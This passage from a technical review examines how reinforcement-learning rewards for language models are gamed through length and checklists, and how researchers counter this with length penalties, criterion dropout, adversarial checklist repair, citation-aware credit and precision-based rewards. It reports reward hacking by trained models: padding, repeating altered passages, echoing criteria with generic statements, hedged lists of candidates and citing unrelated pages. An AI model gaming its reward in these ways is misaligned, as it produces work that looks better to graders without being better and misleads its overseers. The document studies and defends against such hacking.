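| Band, added to the score | Reference of 1,000 words | 1.70 | 0.81 |
| GR3 | α = 0.33, average of 1,500 words | 0.57 | 0.56 |

All four designs reverse the ranking here, but by very different margins, and gentler settings would rank the longer report first. GR3 also sets no absolute limit on length. If every report in the group doubled in length, each would keep the same multiplier. GR3 can shorten reports only by favouring the shorter ones within each group.

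### How-to instructions with and without a length reward

The largest measured effect is on short how-to instructions written without search. Chang and colleagues extracted 351,000 procedures from web pages, such as how to sell a share in a flat or glaze nuts in a slow cooker. The model receives the goal, the materials and the number of steps, and must write each step as one concise sentence. A judge compares the steps with the original procedure rather than a checklist, and fails the answer if it finds any "critical failure" that would prevent someone from reaching the goal. This judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators 80.5% of the time.

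The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GRPO, adding the length reward described above and a reward for correct numbering. They also did preliminary runs without the length reward. The scores are the percentage of answers that pass. The reference procedures average 97 tokens.

| Model | Before training | With the length reward | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.29 | 43.52 (98 tokens) | 54.41 (130 tokens) |
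| Qwen3-8B | 38.52 | 48.62 (97 tokens) | 67.00 (149 tokens) |

Without the length reward, the smaller model scored 11 points higher and the larger one scored 18 points higher. Chang and colleagues attribute the extra score to verbosity hacking. In early experiments, they had found that rewriting a procedure in more words could raise its score even when they tried not to add information.

In seven other models, when reports had the same topic, materials and number of steps, each additional percentage point of length relative to the reference went with about 1.5% higher odds of passing. For the longer reports from the models trained with the length reward, that relationship predicts pass rates of about 56% and 68%. The actual rates were 54% and 67%, so the extra score is about what the added length would predict.

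That doesn't show why longer instructions pass more often, and some of the extra 11 or 18 points could be real improvement. Critical failures include omissions and severe vagueness, and common errors include missing times, quantities and temperatures. One failed recipe for glazed nuts didn't say how long to cook them or whether to leave the lid on. Adding "cover and cook on high for 15 minutes" makes the recipe longer and makes it work.

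Tests with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed that the models trained with the length reward had improved by 8 to 9 points, but these tests didn't score the longer answers. Asking people to compare the two sets of instructions would help separate useful detail from wordiness.

The length reward was too strict to allow much extra detail. Without it, the smaller model's answers averaged 34% longer than the reference. An answer of that length would earn a length reward of only 0.42 instead of 1. A pass was worth 1 point, so the extra words would have had to raise the chance of passing by 58 percentage points to make up for the loss. Both models still gained at least 10 points at the reference length, so they could improve without writing more.

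### GR3 on chat questions

Li and colleagues tested their multiplier on open-ended chat, again without search. A reward model trained on preferences scored the responses, with no checklist. They compared the multiplier with ordinary GRPO on AlpacaEval, which corrects its scores for length, and on Arena-Hard, which they used without a length correction. Each cell gives the benchmark score and the average number of tokens.

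| Model | Training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 (1,139) | 40.1 (737) |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 85.8 (2,374) | 33.9 (1,993) |
| Qwen3-4B | GR3 | 85.9 (1,377) | 44.1 (859) |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 (1,171) | 50.2 (778) |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 90.6 (2,343) | 53.5 (1,670) |
| Qwen3-8B | GR3 | 92.8 (1,178) | 55.8 (765) |

Ordinary GRPO at least roughly doubled answer length. For the smaller model, it raised the uncorrected score by 19 points but lowered the corrected one by 6, which suggests that much of the apparent gain depended on length. GR3 matched or beat GRPO on both benchmarks while keeping answers close to their original length. During training, answers grew at first, then shortened as scores levelled off.

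The researchers chose to multiply by a length penalty because subtracting one let the model gain reward just by shortening its answers. At every strength of subtracted penalty they tried, the model quickly did so and the quality score fell. With multiplication, a poor answer gains little from being short, because there is little reward to multiply. At α = 0.33, a report of average length that grows by 10% needs a score about 2.5% higher to keep the same reward. That is an increase of 0.015 for a report scoring 0.60 and 0.005 for one scoring 0.20.

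The researchers choose the largest α at which a top-scoring answer of average length would almost always keep an advantage of at least zero. Longer top-scoring answers can still fall below the group average, for example when 15 of 16 answers get full marks, and training then discourages them. When all the answers get full marks, length alone determines the ranking, so the researchers discard those groups.

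For chat they used an α of only 0.00133. An answer twice the average length then gets about 0.13% less reward than an equally good answer of average length, yet the answers were little more than half as long as under GRPO. This is probably because many answers in a group had almost the same reward, so GRPO magnified the tiny difference due to length. Checklist scores move in larger steps. If one more criterion is worth 0.05, such a weak penalty would only affect the ranking of answers with nearly equal scores, and a developer training on checklists would have to choose α again.

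### Rewards for reaching a requested length

Long-form writing models often have the opposite problem and stop too soon. In *LONGWRITER-ZERO*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write stories, essays and reports of up to several thousand words, without search. Another model predicts a suitable length range for each request, such as 1,200 to 2,500 words for an article. The length reward is 1 inside the range. For shorter texts, it is the length divided by the lower limit, and for longer texts, it falls steadily to zero at a maximum length.

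A complete 600-word answer to that request would earn only half the length reward, so the reward encourages padding. Wu and colleagues penalised repetition during training, but their model still sometimes inserted slightly altered copies of earlier passages to reach the required length. It also added sophisticated-sounding words that raised its quality reward, whether or not they fitted. Stronger repetition checks reduced these behaviours but did not eliminate them. The finished model still did well in comparisons of whole answers, including some by human judges.

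Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ACE-RL*, combine a target length with a checklist, which makes their reward the closest of these to the ones used for research agents. They average the two equally:

reward = 0.5 × checklist score + 0.5 × length reward

The length reward is 1 within 20% of the target and then declines much more gently than Chang and colleagues' version. At twice the target length it is 0.67, which lowers the total reward by 0.165. The checklists average about 5.5 criteria, and each criterion met adds about 0.09 to the total reward after the averaging. Doubling the length therefore raises the total reward if the longer answer meets two more criteria. In *How2Everything*, an answer twice the reference length would earn almost nothing from the length reward.

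Training with this reward raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on a writing benchmark from 57.0 to 78.6. The main experiments always use the checklist and the length target together, so they don't show how much padding the target prevented or caused.

### Limits and adjustments in benchmarks

Benchmarks can also limit length. The 2025 RAGTIME track at TREC, a yearly series of shared tests for search systems, asked 13 teams for cited reports based on about four million news articles in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. Each request came in two versions, with limits of 2,000 and 10,000 characters (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*). Most submissions went over the limit, and the organisers cut off the excess before scoring.

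The main score is an F1, with sentence support as precision and coverage as recall. Coverage is the share of required facts that a report states and supports with citations. Sentence support is the share of the report's sentences that every cited source fully supports.

People marked most of the short reports, with a language model filling in missing citation judgments. Even the best systems covered only about 23% of the required facts. Two systems had almost equal coverage, 0.232 and 0.227, but support of 0.312 and 0.550. The better-supported one had the higher F1, 0.145 against 0.116. (These are averages over requests, so the F1 formula doesn't reproduce them exactly.)

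F1 penalises unsupported additions but not well-cited padding. Suppose a report has ten sentences, eight of them supported, and covers 4 of 16 required facts. Its F1 is 0.38. Adding ten irrelevant but supported sentences raises support from 0.80 to 0.90 and F1 to 0.39. The character limit discourages such sentences because they take up space that could have gone to another required fact.

The organisers' own system wrote reports averaging 1,319 characters under both limits, and an automatic judge gave it an F1 of 0.562 each time. It ranked second among the short reports but 29th among the long ones, because other systems used the extra space to score higher. One of them raised its coverage from 0.410 to 0.604 under the longer limit. Its support fell from 0.577 to 0.499, but its F1 still rose from 0.410 to 0.523. The automatic judge gave much higher scores than the human markers did, so these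 figures are only a rough guide, but combining coverage with support clearly didn't remove the reward for writing more.

Other benchmarks subtract points for length. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a multi-agent system for answering medical questions, explains that OpenAI's HealthBench Professional deducts 0.0000294 points for each character after the first 2,000. This is about 0.018 points per 100 words, close to the penalty in the break-even example. In tests by the system's developers, answers under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47, those of 2,000 to 3,000 averaged 0.68, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 0.71. The shortest answers left out content that the checklists required. Beyond 5,000 characters, the penalty outweighed the extra checklist points.

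The developers then told the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters. Average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, and the score improved. Avoiding the length penalty would by itself have raised the score by roughly 0.05 points, so the higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the medical advice got better.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) adjusts the scores of ten models for answer length. To estimate the adjustment, the researchers asked two models for concise, default and detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios and measured how the score changed with length. They treat the adjusted scores only as a sensitivity analysis because they applied an estimate from two models to all ten. Asking for more detail changes an answer's content as well as its length, so this kind of adjustment removes some credit for useful detail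 along with any credit for padding.

### Where length penalties fall short

A length limit that barely affects accuracy on easy questions can lower it considerably on hard ones. Li and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics with a limit of 4,000 tokens, including both reasoning and answer. Its accuracy on MATH500 was 86.5%, compared with 87.2% under ordinary GRPO. On the harder AIME problems, it was 32.5%, compared with 41.0%. The questions given to a research agent vary in a similar way, since one may need a paragraph and another a comparison of thirty studies. A length predicted from the question alone also can't account for how much evidence the search will find.

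Comparing the lengths of answers within a group helps, but the result depends on how the comparison is made. One earlier method measured, in standard deviations, how far an answer's length was from the group average. On easy problems, where all the answers were nearly the same length, a few extra tokens could bring a heavy penalty. The model began to skip necessary steps, and its MATH500 accuracy fell to 60.5% at the stronger of two settings. GR3, which divides by the average length instead, reached 88.7%.

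Developers also have to decide which text a length penalty should count. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trained a model with a checklist reward and tested a penalty on its reasoning that began at 8,000 tokens and removed the whole reward at 16,000. With the penalty, accuracy on a test of learning from supplied documents fell from 24.6% to 20.9%, below the 22.8% the model had scored before reinforcement learning. A penalty on everything a research agent generates could similarly discourage searching and planning without shortening a padded report.

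In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), answers quickly grew longer without a length penalty, while the reasoning stayed about the same length. The researchers interpreted this as reward hacking. With the penalty, answers were shorter, and reasoning length increased along with answer length.

There appears to be no published controlled trial of a length penalty on long cited reports by a search agent. *Long-MDR* penalises repeated searches and reasoning turns that use up their budget without producing an action or a correct answer, but it does not penalise long reports. Goel and colleagues limited the length of research plans, but they also changed the checklist marking.

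A research agent under such a penalty might keep its claims and drop the evidence. At 0.02 per 100 words, a bare claim of 15 words lowers the reward by 0.003. The same claim with its evidence, a caveat and a note on a conflicting study might take 60 words and lower it by 0.012. If both versions get the same checklist credit, the shorter one gets the higher reward, and the report becomes denser and harder to check. Leaving citations out of the word count would help a little, but the reward also has to include credit for support, as RAGTIME's score does.

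Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, address part of this problem by combining a length penalty with several rewards for accuracy. They trained models to write long factual answers without search, using checklists of verified facts. If an answer states five of ten facts correctly, contradicts one and omits four, its recall is 5 ÷ 10 and its precision is 5 ÷ 6. A separate model rates how likely the answer's claims are to be true, including those not on the checklist. This reduces the reward for terse false claims, but a true claim still earns full credit even if the text gives the reader no reason to believe it.

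Short answers can exploit a checklist too. With the checklist reward in *Health-SCORE* (2026), answers to health questions averaged 364 tokens, compared with 683 from the original model, and the researchers warn that this doesn't rule out shortcuts. Echoing and hedged enumeration need very few words. "The valve may have come from A, B, C, D or E" is seven words longer than "Supplier C made the valve", which adds only 0.0014 to a length penalty of 0.02 per 100 words. If the judge accepts the list, naming all five suppliers raises the chance of credit from 20% to 100%. A penalty on the number of listed answers targets hedged enumeration directly, though in the medical experiments it also removed useful alternatives.

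## Trials of changed checklists

Besides penalizing length, researchers have tried changing the checklist or the way a judge turns it into a score. Some vary which criteria count from one training step to the next. Others try to exploit the checklist before training and fix the gaps they find, or give no credit for text that is unsupported, false or unnecessary.

### Hiding some of the criteria

Yang and colleagues use Rubric Dropout to weaken tricks that satisfy recurring criteria such as "well-organized". At every step, it leaves a new random selection of each checklist's criteria out of the reward. The method needs no extra judge calls because the judge marks the full checklist in a single call anyway.

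The program must score all the answers to a question on the same selection of criteria, because GRPO compares the answers with one another. Suppose the program scored two identical copies of the bridge report on different criteria. The copy scored on flutter and the deck would get 9 ÷ 9, or 1.0. The copy scored on wind tunnels and the wind speed would get 1.5 ÷ 5, or 0.30. Training would then reinforce the first copy and discourage the second.

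Dropout makes the reward vary more for an answer whose lead depends on a single criterion. Suppose two answers each lead the group average by 4 points, one through a single criterion worth 4 and the other through four criteria worth 1 each. If the program drops each criterion with 50% probability, both leads average 2 points, but the first answer loses its whole lead half the time and the second only one time in sixteen. Yang and colleagues treat this as an intuition about why dropout might work rather than an established mechanism.

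Dropping criteria at random works less well when some are near-duplicates. One medical question in the data asks at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Three of its 16 criteria say in different words that the injury becomes rarer after age 5. If the program drops each criterion independently 50% of the time, all three disappear only about one time in eight, so the statement usually still earns credit. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording before training and drops each group as a whole, which removes all three about half the time.

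Some criteria in the same checklist encourage hacking even with a perfect judge. One requires two synonyms for the injury to appear at least twice each, and another requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity".

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions from RubricHub, without search, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both scored the model's answers to questions from HealthBench-Hard or ResearchQA. Without dropout, the stronger judge's HealthBench-Hard score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The table gives the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600.

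| Test | Model size | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| HealthBench-Hard | 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard | 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| ResearchQA | 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| ResearchQA | 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| ResearchQA | 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gain was on ResearchQA, where dropping half the criteria raised the 8B model's late score from 50.4 to 57.4. Dropout slowed the hacking but did not stop it. By step 600, the model's score had fallen 16.4 points from its peak, and the training judge was still crediting 35% of the ResearchQA criteria against the stronger judge's verdict. Without dropout, those figures were 21.5 points and 43%.

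The medical gains are less certain. Yang and colleagues ran the 4B medical model with half the criteria dropped two times. The first run scored 26.2, as in the table, and the second scored 23.1, about the same as the model trained without dropout. Nearly all the other results come from single runs, so a difference of two or three points could be chance. Block Dropout beat independent dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six combinations of test and model size. However, the 2.8-point difference comes from the second medical run, and the first run of independent dropout beat both Block Dropout runs.

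Stopping early would have worked better than dropout. The 8B model trained without dropout reached 67.5 on ResearchQA at its best, ten points above the dropout model's score late in training. Picking the best of many checkpoints inflates the score slightly, but not by ten points. A developer who can occasionally score checkpoints with a stronger judge could keep the best one, so dropout is more useful when nobody can tell which checkpoint is best.

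Too much dropout also hurts performance. At 60%, the 8B model scored 27.7 on HealthBench-Hard, slightly below its score with no dropout. Another method instead gave more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most. It scored 27.0, which is more evidence that reweighting alone doesn't help.

### Attacking the checklist before training

DR Tulu adds criteria during training, after the agent has found a trick. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for the tricks beforehand. (They are a different team from the one behind Rubric Dropout.) Their method, RubricArmor, starts with a checklist that a language model wrote from the question alone, and repeats four steps:

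1. An attacker model reads the question and checklist, writes an answer that should meet every criterion while failing the task, and describes the defect.
2. The judge marks the answer. If it gets full marks, another model, which can't see the checklist, decides whether the defect is real and serious.
3. A repair model revises the checklist to catch the defect.
4. The judge marks the answer again. The revision stands only if the answer now loses marks and a reviewer agrees that the other valid criteria have survived.

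The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. In one example, the answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but puts the city in Asia. The original checklist covers only the capital, so the answer gets full marks. The repaired checklist adds a criterion about the continent, which catches the mistake. Each repair addresses only one error, however, so this criterion would miss a wrong population figure.

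RubricArmor tested the checklists on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, covering mathematics, code, general knowledge, chat and safety. A checklist was right if it gave the better answer a higher score, and a tie counted as half. RubricArmor's checklists averaged 77.09% over nine sets of pairs. The best rival, ChasingTail, which refines criteria by comparing good answers, averaged 73.97%. The original checklists averaged 70.11%.

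The confirmed bad answers seem to matter. Accuracy was 71.69% when the attacker only described possible defects without writing an answer. It was 72.80% when the attacker wrote answers that met the checklist but weren't deliberately bad, and no model confirmed a defect. The checklists barely grew, from an average of 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on one benchmark, so the gain came mostly from better criteria rather than more of them.

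The team then trained three small Qwen models on 2,000 chat requests, without search. RubricArmor's checklists gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure. RubricArmor led ChasingTail by 0.5 to 1.8 points on length-corrected AlpacaEval. For the 7-billion-parameter model, ChasingTail won slightly more comparisons than RubricArmor before the length correction and fewer after it, which suggests some of its wins came from longer answers.

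That is only indirect evidence about hacking. Even the original checklists improved all three models on length-corrected AlpacaEval, so there may have been little hacking to prevent. A better test would be to train models on the medical questions that produced rambling answers for Mahmoud and colleagues, and compare the answers without using the checklist.

### Credit that depends on cited pages

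Of the methods here, citation-aware rewards come closest to the work of a research agent. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 and 30 billion parameters to search the web and answer questions that take several steps. The answers are short, but the agent also writes an explanation with citations.

Suppose the question is where the designer of the suspension bridge that fell in 1940 was born. A language model splits it into statements with blanks: bridge X fell in 1940, person Y designed X, and Y was born in Z. A statement earns credit only if it passes three tests:

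- The response names everything in the blanks, here the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, Leon Moisseiff and Riga.
- The pages that the response cites support the completed statement.
- A chain of supported statements links it to the final answer.

If the cited pages support the first two statements but not the third, nothing links those two to Riga, so none of the three earns credit. The judge reads at most 20 cited pages, to stop the agent from piling up citations. The reward then combines this score with a check of the final answer:

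reward = correct × (0.7 + 0.3 × share of statements credited ÷ highest share in the group)

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, so a wrong answer gets no reward, however many statements it supports. The table shows the 4B model's accuracy on two web search tests.

| Training | BrowseComp | xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 14.1 | 44.3 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 14.7 | 41.3 |
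| Citation-aware reward | 17.5 | 54.0 |
| Without the chain test | 15.1 | 47.7 |
| Statement credit for wrong answers too | 13.3 | 40.3 |

Zhang and colleagues report that removing one check, the chain test, led a real search agent to hack its reward by finding things that fitted single statements but had nothing to do with its answer. Giving wrong answers credit for their statements left the model worse than it was before reinforcement learning.

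The judge was accurate enough for this job. When the researchers checked 164 of its verdicts on statements by hand, they agreed with 95.1%.

The agents also wrote long reports for DeepResearch Bench, a task none of them had practised in this training. The 30B model scored 37.5 before reinforcement learning, 39.3 after training for correct answers only and 42.0 after training with the citation-aware reward. Its readability score rose too, so nothing suggests that the reports became padded, though the test doesn't measure padding directly.

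The reward would be harder to apply to report writing. Zhang and colleagues note that an open-ended question, unlike a puzzle question, may not state its own requirements. A report on why a bridge fell also has no single answer that, if wrong, could set the whole reward to zero. *DR Tulu* and *DEEPRUBRIC* instead add a citation reward to the checklist score, so a report can make up for weak citations with more coverage.

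### Checking that the required content is there

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives some of the strongest evidence that judges give credit for generic statements. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 medical answers that had each earned credit for a criterion, deleting everything the criterion required and keeping the generic statements. As judges, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted the generic statements instead, the two judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively.

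In another example, a criterion requires the model to ask where a patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives credit. The deletion test used criteria that the judge had already credited, so it may overstate how often this happens in general. The test still suggests that echoing is a bigger problem than the earlier editing tests implied, at least with cheap judges.

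Fan and Yoon have the judge give each criterion three marks: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest mark counts, so an answer that gets 0.9 for satisfaction but 0.1 for content gets 0.1 for that criterion. The reward also falls by up to half if the answer is irrelevant, incoherent or wordy. Between stages of training, a language model rewrites vague criteria, and the program shifts weight towards the kinds of criterion that the model being trained fails most often.

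The full method beat ordinary GRPO on every medical test, but a much simpler change often did nearly as well. On HealthBench-Hard, Qwen3-4B scored 10.6 for accuracy after ordinary GRPO and 13.0 with the full method. It scored 13.3 with Dr. GRPO, which keeps the old checklists and removes the division by the standard deviation. Qwen3-8B scored 10.3 with the full method and 9.7 with Dr. GRPO. Each model was trained once, so neither difference is strong evidence that one method is better. Removing the evidence checks from the full method lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 1.2 points.

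### Penalising errors and unneeded sentences

The most obvious remedy for missing absence criteria is to add some. Ryu and colleagues added two to every checklist, one requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and one requiring every claim to be correct. They also tried a new reward, FORK, which combines coverage with precision. It works as follows:

1. A language model splits the answer into sentences and finds which ones help to meet each criterion.
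2. Each criterion has one credit, which those sentences share equally. If four sentences all describe the flutter, each gets a quarter.
3. The judge sets a threshold, and sentences with enough credit count as necessary.
4. The judge separately decides whether each sentence is correct. Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct.
5. The reward is the F1 of precision and coverage, or a version that gives coverage slightly more weight.

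Suppose a report covers 60% of the checklist and 12 of its 20 sentences are necessary and correct. Coverage and precision are both 0.60, so the reward is 0.60. Adding ten sentences, one of them necessary and correct, might raise coverage to 0.65 but would lower precision to 13 ÷ 30, or 0.43. The reward would fall to 0.52, whereas the usual reward would have risen.

These results are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answering medical questions without search, as graded by GPT-5.4. The comparisons with the original model did not use the checklist.

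| Training reward | Coverage (%) | Precision (%) | Preferred to the original (%) | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | | 2,432 |
| Usual checklist | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1 | 9,195 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3 | 8,457 |
| New criteria added at each step | 38.7 | 26.8 | 10.6 | 8,736 |
| Preference for the whole answer | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4 | 3,584 |
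| FORK | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0 | 3,533 |

The two added criteria hardly helped. RubricHub's medical checklists average about 30 criteria, so two more carry little weight, and a criterion that every answer fails has no effect under GRPO. Adding two criteria worked much better in the study by He et al., where a single failure reduced the whole reward to zero.

FORK kept most of the extra coverage and removed most of the extra length. On science questions, a version with more weight on coverage raised the share of comparisons won from 38.6% to 61.5%. On ResearchQA, that share rose from 16.1% to 67.1%, but coverage fell from 64.4% to 58.9%.

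The fifth row of the table shows a simpler reward, which gives the model 1 point when a judge prefers its answer to the original model's based on coverage, necessity and correctness. This reward did almost as well in the comparisons, so FORK's main advantage is higher coverage. Both rewards also train the model on qualities that the final judge was instructed to favor. FORK's win rate was higher, at 84.8%, with a second set of instructions for the judge, but human readers haven't compared the answers.

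In research reports, FORK could penalize a surprising finding that the checklist's writer didn't anticipate, because it uses the checklist to define which sentences are necessary. The judge also decides what is correct without reading any sources. The answers were rated 4.81 out of 7 for factual correctness, close to the original model's 4.90, so FORK avoided the usual loss of accuracy but didn't make the model more accurate.

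*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a way to give errors more weight without counting sentences. The researchers sorted each checklist's criteria into two to five groups, such as the stages of a medical consultation. An answer earns credit for a group only if it meets all the group's criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. The table gives Qwen3-4B's scores on the physicians' criteria mentioned earlier, averaged over three training runs with each reward.

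| Reward | Score on the physicians' criteria |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 |
| Usual weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Same, with half the length limit | 27.1 |
| Criteria grouped, wording unchanged | 34.9 |
| Groups rewritten, without failure clauses | 34.5 |
| Groups rewritten, with failure clauses | 36.8 |
| One overall mark for the whole checklist | 36.7 |

Grouping recovered about a third of the loss. The failure clauses added only 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. A single overall mark did as well as the full method, so the benefit seems to come mainly from no longer rewarding each criterion separately. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly changed the score, which suggests that length was not the main problem.

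In the earlier editing test from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, naming an item without analysing it raised the usual reward by 7.3 points but the full method's reward by only 2.2. Recommending an unnecessary test lowered the full method's reward by 5.8 points. However, a model trained with the full method can still gain reward by adding material for another group, and its answers ran to 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model.

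*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) goes further by using a gate. Its forecasting agent receives its checklist score as a reward, or −1 if the judge finds a fatal error such as a fabricated fact. Applied to a whole research report, such a gate would have the same weakness as an all-or-nothing contradiction check. Scoring each segment of the agent's work separately avoids this, and a developer could do the same with the sections of a report.

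### Costs and reach

The table compares the drawbacks of each change and the forms of coverage hacking it could plausibly reduce. Most entries are inferences from how the methods work, because few trials measured the four forms separately.

| Change | Added cost | Could reduce | Mostly leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping criteria | Almost none | Echoing with stock phrases | Length, padding, hedged lists |
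| Attack and repair | Several model calls per round, once per question | Echoing, hedged lists | Length, padding |
| Citation-aware credit | A judge reads the cited pages for every answer | Echoing, hedged lists where one answer is right | Length, well-cited padding |
| Evidence checks | Three marks per criterion, and revisions between stages | Echoing, some padding | Hedged lists |
| Grouped criteria | One rewrite per question | Echoing, bare mentions | Length, padding in other groups |
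| FORK | Several judging steps for every answer | Length, padding | Hedged lists |

Dropping criteria does little to reduce padding because it lowers the expected gain from a claim, p·w, and the expected loss, q·v, in the same proportion, so a claim that was worth adding before is still worth adding. RubricArmor might miss padding because its attacker has to produce a serious failure, and a report that answers the question but is three pages too long may not count as one.

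FORK penalises extra sentences but not extra candidates within a sentence. A report can hedge by listing all five valve suppliers in one sentence, and if the judge accepts that sentence for the criterion about supplier C, it counts as both necessary and correct. To prevent this, the criterion itself has to require the report to commit to one supplier. An attack could expose this kind of gap before training.

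Work done once per question takes much less compute than work repeated for every answer. At ten model calls a round for seven rounds, attacking the checklists for DR Tulu's 9,000 questions would take 630,000 calls, fewer than DR Tulu's judge made in marking about a million reports. FORK would add several steps for each of those reports, and a report with 200 sentences, marked on 30 criteria, has 6,000 possible matches to consider. Checking precision on a random sample of sentences from each report would take less compute, but the reward would be noisier, and GRPO could then magnify differences due only to chance.
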